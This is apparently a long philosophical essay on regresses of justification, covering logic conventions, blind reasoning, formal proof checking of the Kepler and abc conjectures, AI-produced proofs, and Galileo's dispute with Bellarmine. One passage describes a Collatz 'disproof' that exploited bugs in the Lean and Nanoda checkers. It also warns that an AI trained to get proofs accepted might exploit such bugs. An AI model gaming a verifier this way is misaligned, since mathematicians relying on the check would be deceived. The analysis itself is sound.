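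Ryle's account also doesn't explain why some habits of reasoning are better than others. Someone who knows that rain makes lawns wet may habitually conclude from a wet lawn that it has rained. He too moves from premises to a conclusion without consulting a rule, but he will be wrong when the water came from a sprinkler.

### Is logic a set of conventions?

In 1936, the American philosopher W. V. Quine used Carroll's regress against the view that people create the truths of logic by deciding how to use words such as "if", "not" and "every". On this view, modus ponens is a good rule because people made it one, much as they made it true that bishops move diagonally by deciding on the rules of chess.

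There are infinitely many truths of logic, so nobody could adopt them one by one, and the conventions have to be general. One of them might say that whenever a statement is true, and an "if" statement leading from it to a second statement is also true, the second statement is true. Suppose that "It is Tuesday" and "If it is Tuesday, the bins go out" are both true. When we apply the convention to them, we get:

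If these two statements are true, "The bins go out" is true.

The two statements are true, so we conclude that "The bins go out" is true. But to draw that conclusion, we have combined an "if" statement with its first half to get the second half, which is the kind of step the convention was supposed to authorise. If we apply the convention again to authorise this step, we get a longer "if" statement and the same problem, so we need logic to derive logic from the conventions.

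Quine considered whether people might avoid the regress by adopting the conventions through their behavior and putting them into words later, just as they speak a language before anyone writes its grammar. He conceded that this agrees with what people do and avoids the regress, but he doubted that it explains much. If people agree that "Cambridge" will mean the one in England unless somebody says otherwise, we can say what they agreed and when. But if nobody could have stated a convention before following it, calling it a convention may add nothing to the observation that people firmly accept logic. Some philosophers have since defended this version against the charge that it is empty. The regress counts only against conventions that people must state before they can follow them.

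### Blind but blameless reasoning

Whether or not logic is a convention, people follow rules such as modus ponens without first giving themselves a reason to. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Paul Boghossian asks what entitles them to do so. In his example, he learns from a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees from a calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing there today.

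An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, but validity alone doesn't justify a person in drawing the conclusion. Suppose someone had gone straight from "x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, and n is greater than 2" to "xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ". This is Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s after mathematicians had tried for more than three centuries. The step is valid, but a person who took it without knowing of a proof would have had no justification for his conclusion. Nor is validity alone enough for simple inferences. A simple inference is presumably one that people can easily see to be valid, and then their justification comes from seeing that it is valid.

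So perhaps the reasoner must be able to know, just by thinking about it, that his premises support his conclusion. Suppose he knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this to the inference about Argerich, he has to reason that it is by modus ponens and is therefore valid. Boghossian argues that this reasoning itself uses modus ponens, so the reasoner already needs the entitlement he was trying to get. Seeing directly that this one inference is valid doesn't help either, because he still has to infer that he is justified in believing the conclusion.

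The British philosopher Crispin Wright suggested in reply that seeing that the conclusion follows might directly justify someone in accepting it, just as seeing the sky justifies them in believing that it is blue. Boghossian thinks it is more like predicting rain from dark clouds, which involves an inference even if nobody mentions it. Wright claimed only that Boghossian had not refuted the reply, not that it was attractive. This seems fair, since Boghossian's test for when an inference is involved is rough and hardly decisive.

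Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be blind but blameless, meaning that a person can make them without being able to give a reason and still not be at fault. Gilbert Harman can easily explain this, since he thinks people may keep the beliefs and methods they start with until a conflict arises among them. Michael Williams similarly lets Colin rely on his plan until there is a definite reason for doubt. Boghossian objects to Harman that we need some logic to tell when beliefs conflict. This is also awkward for coherentists, who cannot call a system of beliefs consistent without relying on rules of inference.

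His explanation is that nobody can have the concept "if" without being disposed to reason by modus ponens. Someone who did not reason this way could not think "If today is the 20th, Argerich is playing". So nobody could check the rule before starting to use it, and we cannot blame anyone for failing to.

This can't be true of every concept. Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, invented the word "tonk" to show why. Its rules let us infer "p tonk q" from "p", and "q" from "p tonk q", so we could get from "It is Tuesday" to "The moon is made of cheese" in two steps. Boghossian replies that nobody could really follow such rules, since a person who infers everything from anything is no longer reasoning.

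Boghossian has a harder example in "aqua", supposedly a substance that makes up water and is itself made of H₂O. Its rules let us infer that something is aqua if it is water, and that it is H₂O if it is aqua. Someone could learn these rules, but it would be absurd if he could find out the chemistry of water by learning a word. Boghossian calls the concept defective because nobody can have it without believing in aqua. A better version would say only that if there is such a substance, it is aqua, which leaves people free to doubt that there is one. We can't improve "if" in this way, because the improved version would itself begin with "if". Boghossian thinks we may use the concept as it stands because we have no alternative.

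### Objections to Boghossian

Timothy Williamson, who wrote the other half of the symposium, denies that people must reason in a particular way to have a concept. *Epistemological Conceptions of Analyticity* (2011) gives the logician Vann McGee as a real-life example. McGee's *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (1985) considers the 1980 US presidential election. Polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with a second Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. It was also reasonable to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But in that case Carter was obviously more likely to win.

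Many logicians think that McGee is wrong, but it would be odd to say that he doesn't understand "if". Boghossian can answer that McGee still has the disposition to reason by modus ponens but suppresses it. Williamson responds that an expert may gradually lose even the disposition, as people lose other habits, and still understand the word as well as before. McGee's example is less damaging to Boghossian than it looks, because McGee objects to modus ponens only when the conclusion contains a second "if", so Boghossian could tie the concept to a narrower rule that still covers the concert example.

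Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, object that facts about concepts cannot basically explain why people are justified in using modus ponens. They think a method of reasoning is justified if we need it for some project that reason requires of us. A sceptic will ask of either account why needing a rule should make it lead to the truth. Boghossian deliberately leaves aside whether a rule must be valid and deals only with blame. But a blameless belief can still be false, as when a child has heard only one side of a family quarrel and believes it.

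Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, holds that being justified in making an inference is worthless unless one can also justify the claim that it is valid. This is too strong for someone working out whether to go to a concert, who has no need to defend his logic, but it is much more plausible in a dispute. If Boghossian is right, Achilles may blamelessly infer Z, but he has nothing to offer the Tortoise. Boghossian has become less sure of his account, and writes in *What is inference?* (2012) that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine that account.

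### Telling someone how to reason

If Achilles cannot give the Tortoise a reason, he might try to teach it the rule. The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1974 that this would not work for the most basic rules. His target was again Quine, who by 1951 held that we could revise any law of logic in the light of experience, just as physicists replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's. Kripke imagined someone who does not infer "This raven is black" from "All ravens are black". Telling him that every universal statement implies each of its instances would not help, because that is another universal statement, which he would have to apply to the one about ravens.

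Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, question two assumptions in this argument. The first is that a person follows a rule by drawing inferences from it. But a tennis player who has decided to come to the net after every first serve can do so without working out each time what his decision requires. The second is that the person must already be able to make such inferences when he hears the rule. They see no reason why he could not start making them then.

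Boghossian and Wright offer a different argument, about a man called Harry. He can look at a tray and judge that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he doesn't infer that this biscuit, if it is on the tray, is a chocolate finger. Suppose someone tells him that from any statement of the form "All Fs are G" he may infer that this, if it is an F, is a G. This rule is about all such statements, so Harry has to understand it using his own idea of "all", which doesn't cover particular cases. If it did, he would already be committed to the inference, and the rule would only be a reminder. Boghossian and Wright think the same difficulty arises for any logical word whose rule we cannot state without using that word or an equivalent.

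Hearing the rule might still change how Harry reasons, but it would do so by causing the change, as repeated practice might, not by giving him a reason. Teachers and parents produce much agreement this way, and nobody could follow an argument without such training or an inborn tendency to reason. An argument can therefore persuade only someone who already makes some inferences without being given a reason to.

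This excludes very few people. Disputants are far more likely to differ over principles of evidence than over modus ponens, and a proof assistant applies its rules mechanically, without needing a reason to. People can even argue about a rule of logic if they share enough of the others, as logicians do when they discuss McGee's election example. But if Ruth agrees that the surveyor was careful, and that if he was careful the fence is on Colin's land, and still denies that it is, Colin has no further reason to give her. Her admissions oblige her to accept his claim, and he can tell her so, but she needs to make an inference to see it.

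## Stopping at a machine-checked proof: the Kepler conjecture and the abc conjecture

Mathematicians argue about whether long proofs contain mistakes, but rarely about basic rules of inference such as modus ponens. A published proof omits many small steps that its author expects experts to fill in, and experts sometimes disagree about whether anyone can fill in a particular step. They can now try to settle such a dispute by writing out every step in a formal language and having a computer check it.

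### Axioms, formal proofs and kernels

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof. A formal proof starts from axioms and definitions and reaches its conclusion by a fixed list of rules of inference, with no step left out. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows the idea. Let S(n) be the number after n, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3). Two axioms describe addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Then:

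2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

Anyone who asks for a reason for one of these steps gets a definition or an axiom, and there the reasons stop. Stopping is the third option of the trilemma, and Hans Albert regarded it as dogmatism wherever the chain stops. But unlike Colin and Ruth, two mathematicians can agree on the stopping points before they start. They can also treat the axioms as assumptions rather than basic beliefs, and claim only that the theorem follows from them.

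A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and its kernel is the small part that people have to trust. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) describe the kernel of HOL Light, the assistant they used most. The kernel has ten rules of inference and three axioms, so it separates rules from premises, which Achilles confused in his notebook. One axiom is that there are infinitely many things, and another is that two functions are equal if they always give the same output. The third, the axiom of choice, lets mathematicians pick one member from each of any number of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking.

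The kernel is only a few hundred lines of code, and no other part of HOL Light can turn a statement into a theorem. A mistake elsewhere in the program may prevent it from finding a proof, but should not produce a false theorem.

### Hales's proof and its referees

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges, in which each layer sits in the hollows of the layer below. Balls stacked this way fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved Kepler's claim in 1998 with the help of long computer calculations.

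The referees could not check all of the Kepler proof. Hales and colleagues quote the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, who wrote that the referees had found the many details they checked "essentially correct in every case" and had formed "a strong degree of conviction" about the approach. The full proof appeared in 2006, although the referees had not completely certified it. Their conviction was good evidence, but a reader who did not share it could only try to check the same proof, with the same difficulty.

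In 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, which a large international team completed in 2014. They rewrote the argument to suit the computer and kept revising it as problems came up in the formal proof. In the new version, a denser packing would have to contain a ball whose neighbours add up to more than 12. A neighbour that touches the ball counts as 1, one whose centre is 2.52 radii from the ball's centre counts as 0, and those in between count proportionally. The proof only has to consider groups of at most 15 neighbours. A computer lists every pattern they could form, and further calculations show that none is possible.

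Checking the main part of the formal proof takes about five hours on one processor. That leaves three large sets of calculations. Two take less than a day each, and the third, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, takes about 5,000 hours, or seven months. The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious error they found was in the "main estimate", the hardest part of the original text. It could be repaired, so the referees had been right about the approach, although they had missed the mistake. Hales and colleagues do not claim to have verified the 1998 proof itself, because they formalised the new version.

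The formal proof also combines results from two proof assistants. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) states the aim of a complete proof in a single assistant, but the team checked one of the calculations in a different one, Isabelle. In HOL Light, they proved that Kepler was right if the inequalities and the list of patterns are correct. A person still has to confirm that the list checked in Isabelle is the one assumed in HOL Light, and then infer the conjecture by modus ponens. A critic could object to this manual step, but it is far easier to inspect than the 1998 proof.

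Few mathematicians have gone to such trouble. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's is called the de Bruijn factor, and it is probably very large in some fields. But AI has cut the labour. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, the proof assistant used in the disputes below. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he says that Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's last theorem in Lean, and that an AI did the work in 11 days.

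### Mochizuki's claimed proof

The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the product of all the different primes that divide any of the three, each used only once. For 7 + 8 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, much larger than c. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. The conjecture limits how often c can be much larger than the product. For any power greater than 1, it allows only finitely many cases in which c exceeds the product raised to that power.

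In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture using inter-universal Teichmüller theory, a new theory he had developed. The papers were long and full of new terms, and they depended on a large body of his earlier work. For years other mathematicians doubted the proof but could not refute it. Quanta Magazine (2018) quotes Frank Calegari, who had written that critics were reluctant to speak up "because they can't point to any definitive error".

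Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix thought they had found a gap in Mochizuki's claimed proof after a week of discussions with him and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi in Kyoto in March 2018. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they conclude that there is no proof and that small changes will not rescue the strategy. They object to the argument in his third paper for Corollary 3.12, on which the rest of the proof depends.

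Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians who want to examine the theory using Lean, explains the disputed step. Corollary 3.12 states that one number is no greater than another. Mochizuki argues that there are two ways to calculate the first number. The direct way gives its exact value. The other way, a long calculation using his theory, gives a range of possible values, none greater than the second number. If both ways calculate the same thing, the exact value must lie in the range, and the corollary follows.

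Scholze and Stix doubted that the two calculations could be compared. They drew a diagram of the copies of the number line that the argument uses and found that two routes through it give different scales. The scales differ by a factor equal to the average of the first n square numbers, where n depends on the details of the argument. For n = 5, the factor is 11, the average of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. It is as if someone changed pounds into euros, euros into dollars and dollars back into pounds, and ended up with 11 times as much money. Loosening the inequality to allow for the difference would make it too weak to prove the conjecture.

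Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated several things as identical when his theory keeps them separate. Project LANA partly supports him. It agrees that the scales in the diagram conflict, and notes that Mochizuki accepts this too, but it doesn't think his argument has to use the diagram.

### Why the experts could not settle it

Mochizuki's supporters thought the critics had misunderstood the theory, and the critics thought nobody had shown them how the step works. This resembles the experimenters' regress. To tell whether Scholze has understood the theory well enough to judge the step, we would want to see whether he judges it correctly, but the two sides disagree about which judgement is correct.

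The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, according to the blog post *Latest on abc*. The post quotes Scholze, who had not changed his mind, and Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had spent years trying to verify the proof and saw little change in opinion since 2018. Another post, *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*, relayed a secondhand report that the editors knew of the objections but did not intend to reveal their answers to them. The journal therefore ruled on the proof without giving the critics a new reason to change their minds.

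Others have tried to settle the dispute. In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential flaw in Mochizuki's theory. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, arguing that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete but that Joshi's own papers supply a robust version of the theory. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes the field as deadlocked and reports that most experts still regard the conjecture as open.

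Project LANA has members from both sides of the dispute. Hoshi took part in the 2018 discussions alongside Mochizuki, and Kedlaya is one of the doubters quoted in 2020. The group has so far spent most of its time trying to state the disputed step precisely enough for Lean. For example, Mochizuki says the output of his procedure is "linked" to its input by an isomorphism, which matches two structures part for part. Project LANA points out that any two objects of the relevant kind can be matched in some way, so the claim is empty until someone specifies which match he means.

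By July 2026 the group had reduced the problem to one equation, under which two constructions agree if certain data are chosen suitably. Its members believe that Corollary 3.12 would follow from this equation, which they can't prove but don't think is obviously false. Many, but not all, of them believe that the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise. In ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the group says it does not yet know whether the gap is in the mathematics or in its own understanding.

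Mochizuki (2025) also calls formalisation in Lean an important goal. His group has written code to fill the gap, but it leaves many parts unexplained. Agreeing on a checker is progress because the parties can now argue about an equation rather than about who understands the theory.

A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would be very hard to reject. The conjecture can be stated in a few lines of ordinary arithmetic, so a reader who didn't know Mochizuki's theory could still check that the right statement had been proved. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the programmers had mistranslated his definitions, just as Weber could say that his rivals had built poor detectors.

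### Who checks the checker?

A referee can make mistakes, and so can whoever checks the referee, and so can a program. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, calls this an infinite regress of verifiers. The kinds of verifier he lists include all three options of the trilemma. A "meta-verifier" checks other verifiers and needs another verifier to check it. A "self-verifier" checks itself, but an error may cause it to report that it has none, much as Roxanne's petrol gauge would have passed her test even if it was broken. People accept an "axiomatically correct" verifier without justification.

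Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can make a proof more probable but never certain, and that the chain usually ends with a human whose mind nobody can verify. This is right, but the chance of error can still be very small. Suppose one in ten long proofs is wrong, and a checker accepts every correct proof and one wrong proof in 1,000. Out of 10,000 proofs, it accepts 9,000 correct ones and one wrong one. If a second checker is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, about one in nine million of the proofs that pass both is wrong.

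As with witnesses, a second checker helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If one wrong proof in 10,000 gets past both checkers, about one in 90,000 of the proofs that pass both is wrong, even though each checker is as reliable as before.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with the help of AI. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in Nanoda.

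In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes an account of how the bug was fixed. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report. According to Machine Logic, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs too.

Even if the kernel is sound, a bug elsewhere in the program can cause it to report a result wrongly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a flaw in code for handling text, outside the kernel. Hales and colleagues had thought a false theorem in HOL Light extremely unlikely unless somebody deliberately attacked the program. This is reassuring about a proof that a mathematician has written in good faith, but less so about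 one from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, because such a system might find a bug without anyone intending it to.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A critic can accept that a proof is correct and still reject one of its axioms. Some mathematicians avoid the axiom of choice, for example, because it implies that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. They can still agree with Hales that his theorem follows from the axioms of HOL Light. It would be worse if the axioms contradicted one another, because even a perfect kernel would then accept a proof of any statement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust the usual axioms partly for a reason that a kernel cannot check, which is that about a century of use has not turned up a contradiction.

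The formal statement may also fail to say what people meant. Flyspeck describes a packing of balls of radius 1 by the positions of their centres, no two of which may be less than 2 apart. The theorem says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of centres within a distance r of the origin is at most:

πr³/√18 + cr²

A ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Dividing by r³ therefore shows that the density, apart from a small effect at the edge, is at most π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term shrinks to zero as r grows, which leaves Kepler's 74 per cent.

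Suppose someone had typed 3 instead of 2 for the smallest distance between centres. Balls of radius 1.5 around the centres could not overlap, so the original balls could fill at most 1/1.5³ of the space, or about 30 per cent. The theorem would be true and easy to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof, but it would not be Kepler's conjecture. A person has to notice such a mistake, but needs to read only the definitions and the final statement to do so.

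The same question arose in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Superinteressante reports that the proof passed Lean and several checkers written by other people, but that mathematicians were still discussing whether it answers the original question.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

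On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 groups of problems. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports its warning that some results without Lean proofs could contain issues.

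In August, OpenAI had been able to promise more. Quartz (2026) reports that Lean proofs of ten earlier results contained no "sorry", the word Lean users type in place of a missing step. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company took responsibility for the correctness of those proofs.

Problems with the October release appeared within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found it. A kernel would reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, so a complete formal proof cannot contain this sort of error, though the manuscript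 accompanying it can.

Independent readers have had mixed success with the rest. Andrew Sutherland, of MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI rubbish. A mathematician reports in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When a result has no Lean proof, the colleague cannot just check the statement and run the program, so he has to rely on a text he cannot follow.

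Selection is also a problem. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. A faulty argument can seem to prove anything, however remarkable, so picking out the remarkable results may raise the share of faulty ones. Levine found a similar effect with his random numbers when he kept only the best thresholds. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unchecked proofs. The checked proofs don't need this, because the model's failure on thousands of other problems doesn't make a correct proof weaker.

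In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. A day later, two organisations that develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof, using several independent checkers and a stripped-down copy of the proof that could not run malicious code. Two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, although somebody has to check those proofs too.

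The organisations could start from an existing formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written it for Mathlib before there was any proof it could have been adjusted to fit. Within a day of the proof's release, mathematicians therefore had strong reasons to accept it, although nobody had read it in full, while Mochizuki's four papers were still in dispute after 14 years.

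## Disputing what counts as a reason: Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine

Mochizuki and his critics disagree about one step in a proof, but they could probably all accept a proof that Lean had checked. In other disputes, the two sides have no such test because they disagree about what counts as evidence. Philosophers often illustrate this with the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading theologian in Rome, about whether the Earth moves.

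### The dispute as philosophers tell it

In 1610 Galileo reported that he had seen the moons of Jupiter and thousands of unknown stars through a telescope. He also found that Venus has phases like the Moon's. He took these discoveries as support for Copernicus, who had argued in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun. As philosophers tell the story, Bellarmine set the discoveries aside because the Bible describes the Sun as moving.

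The American philosopher Richard Rorty asked in 1979 why the Bible should not be an excellent source of evidence about the heavens. His answer, quoted in MacFarlane's *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, was that "Galileo, so to speak, won the argument" and that we have all inherited his ideas about what is relevant. Rorty doubted that anyone could show that Galileo's dispute with Bellarmine differed in kind from a political one, such as Lenin's with Kerensky.

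Boghossian set out an argument for epistemic relativism in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) in order to refute it. Galileo relies on observation, deduction and induction. Bellarmine also relies on revelation, and accepts some claims about the heavens because they are in the Bible. Bellarmine can defend trusting the Bible only by citing the Bible, and Galileo can defend trusting observation only by citing things that people have observed. Epistemic relativists conclude that evidence justifies a belief only relative to a system of principles, and that no system is the correct one.

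Sextus had described a similar difficulty, now called the problem of the criterion. To find out whether a method is good, we need to know whether its results are true, but to find out whether they are true, we need a good method. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished two ways to begin. A particularist starts with things he is sure he knows, such as that he has two hands, and keeps the methods whose results agree with them. A methodist starts with a method, such as trusting his senses, and accepts its results. Chisholm was a particularist, and admitted that he was begging the question against methodists and sceptics. His approach would not have settled the dispute about the Earth, because a particularist who was sure the Earth stood still would have kept the methods whose results agreed with that belief.

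### Bellarmine's letter to Foscarini

Bellarmine looked through the telescope, as Vanrie and Van Dyck point out in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo* (2021), and he asked the astronomers at the Jesuit college in Rome for their opinion. Boghossian mistakenly repeats a story that Bellarmine refused to look.

Bellarmine explained his position in his *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo’s Claim in favor of Heliocentrism*, written in April 1615 to a friar who had defended Copernicus. He allows mathematicians to suppose that the Earth moves if this gives them better calculations. He thinks it dangerous to say that it really moves, because the Council of Trent had forbidden Catholics to read the Bible against the common view of the Church Fathers, who took the passages about the Sun literally. But he says that if there were a true demonstration that the Earth goes round the Sun, the Church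 would have to explain those passages with great care, and should admit that it had not understood them rather than call the demonstrated claim false. He will not believe that such a demonstration exists until somebody shows him one.

So Bellarmine did not think that scripture overruled anything an astronomer might prove. He even claimed that observation supported his side. He writes that someone on a ship who sees the shore move away knows this is an illusion, but that a wise man has no such error to correct about the Sun, because he "clearly experiences that the earth stands still".

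Bellarmine's distinction between a useful assumption and a true description was familiar. *At the Roots of the 1616 Decree* describes how the theologian Andreas Osiander, in his introduction to Copernicus's book, presented the moving Earth as an aid to calculation. Astronomers knew that quite different models could fit the same observations. The phases of Venus counted against Ptolemy's ancient system, in which the Sun and planets all circle the Earth, but they fitted Copernicus's system and Tycho Brahe's equally well. In Brahe's system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Bellarmine was therefore right that nobody had yet demonstrated that the Earth moves.

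Another of Bellarmine's arguments is much worse. Solomon wrote that the Sun rises and sets, and Bellarmine thinks a man whose wisdom came from God was unlikely to contradict anything "capable of being demonstrated". Bellarmine is using a passage whose meaning is in dispute to predict that no one will demonstrate that the Earth moves around the Sun.

In March 1616 the Congregation of the Index, which controlled which books Catholics could read, suspended Copernicus's book until it was corrected. The verdict gave Galileo no new reason to think that the Earth stands still.

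### Two rules and a case that might fall under either

Vanrie and Van Dyck argue that Boghossian has misdescribed the disagreement. Galileo also believed that the Bible was the word of God and could not be false, though people could misread it. He thought the same about nature, which theologians traditionally called God's other book. The two men therefore accepted the same sources, and they largely agreed about what to do when the sources seemed to conflict:

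- The rule of prudence applies to questions that observation and reasoning might settle. Nobody should commit the Bible to an answer that someone may later disprove.
- The rule of consensus applies to matters of faith. Catholics should follow the reading on which the Church Fathers agreed.

Galileo applied the rule of prudence, because he expected further discoveries to show that the Earth moves. Bellarmine applied the rule of consensus. He held that everything in the Bible is a matter of faith because of who said it, even when the topic has nothing to do with faith. Otherwise, he argued, a person could deny that Abraham had two sons without committing heresy. Galileo complained that his opponents were begging the question, since astronomy had already put their reading of the Bible in doubt. Vanrie and Van Dyck reply that Bellarmine could have made the same complaint, since theology had already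 put the astronomy in doubt.

They conclude that both men were equally rational. The tradition the two shared didn't cover the telescope's discoveries, and each man extended it in a reasonable way. They also argue that the two disagreed about what counted as evidence, not merely about how much weight to give it. On this account, Galileo thought that the Bible gave no independent evidence about the Earth's motion, and Bellarmine thought that the new observations gave no grounds for believing Copernicus.

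They show convincingly that Bellarmine was not just protecting a dogma. But they also attribute to him the view that the Copernican hypothesis could never be directly observed, whereas in the letter he only expresses "very great doubts" about a demonstration and asks to see one. So the two men agreed that a demonstration would oblige the Church to reread the Bible, but disagreed about how likely one was. They perhaps also disagreed about what would qualify, since Galileo treated the steady success of his research as a sign that it was approaching the truth.

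Better evidence for the Earth's motion came later. In 1728 James Bradley reported a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, which he explained by the Earth's motion, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the slight change in a star's direction as the Earth moves round the Sun. Vanrie and Van Dyck think that an appeal to later astronomy begs the question against Bellarmine, because it relies on Galileo's way of deciding. Their objection would be more persuasive if Bellarmine had said that no such finding could change his mind.

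### Relativism and its critics

One of Boghossian's two replies to the relativist extends his account of blind reasoning from rules of logic to principles of evidence. A person may use the principles he finds himself with, and has to justify them only if he meets a genuine alternative with an impressive record.

Boghossian also denies that Bellarmine had a genuine alternative to Galileo's basic principles. Bellarmine trusted his eyes when he read the Bible and when he saw that the Moon was half full. He expected to find the same words in the Bible the next day, and he deduced what they implied about the heavens. Boghossian thinks it would be arbitrary for such a person to reject observation only when the structure of the heavens was in question. The most charitable reading is that Bellarmine thought he had ordinary evidence that God had written the Bible. In that case, he shared Galileo's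 basic principles but held a surprising theory about the world.

MacFarlane answers that basic principles often conflict. I may infer by induction that all swans are white and then see a black one, and I have to decide whether to trust the inference or my eyes. Such a conflict does not make my principles incoherent. Someone who accepts revelation can likewise balance it against observation, perhaps by asking for more evidence than usual before he believes something that seems to contradict the Bible.

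MacFarlane also thinks principles such as Boghossian's are too vague to settle much. Induction lets us draw a general conclusion once we have seen a pattern "often enough", but how often is enough depends on what we already believe. A chemist may need only one sample to find the melting point of a pure metal, whereas a pollster needs a thousand voters. MacFarlane suggests that Bellarmine and Galileo could have followed the same rule for changing their minds and still disagreed because they started with different probabilities. Each would then be justified, given his starting point.

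This is a mild relativism, since it keeps one rule that applies to everybody. Vanrie and Van Dyck also keep some limits, saying that Bellarmine would have been irrational if he had simply ignored the telescope. Mild versions avoid a standard objection to stronger ones. If every claim about justification holds only relative to a system, then so does the relativist's own claim, and Boghossian can reject it from within his own system. Even mild relativism implies that two people with the same evidence may be justified in contradictory beliefs, such as that the Earth moves and that it doesn't, but it doesn't imply that both beliefs are true.

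### Hinge commitments and deep disagreement

In the last years of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein made notes on this subject that his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He observed that people check particular stories about Napoleon, but not whether every report of him is a forgery or an illusion. A historian who doubted all the reports at once would have nothing to check any of them against. Wittgenstein compared the things we do not doubt to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn.

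A hinge commitment is something we take for granted, without holding it for reasons, so that we can ask questions at all. Like a basic belief, it stops the chain of reasons. But foundationalists say that a basic belief is justified, while on the usual reading of Wittgenstein a hinge is neither justified nor unjustified. A sceptic will say that this only gives a new name to an unsupported claim. But his own questions also depend on hinges, such as the assumption that his words mean today what they meant yesterday. He therefore shares some of our commitments, though this doesn't show that they are true.

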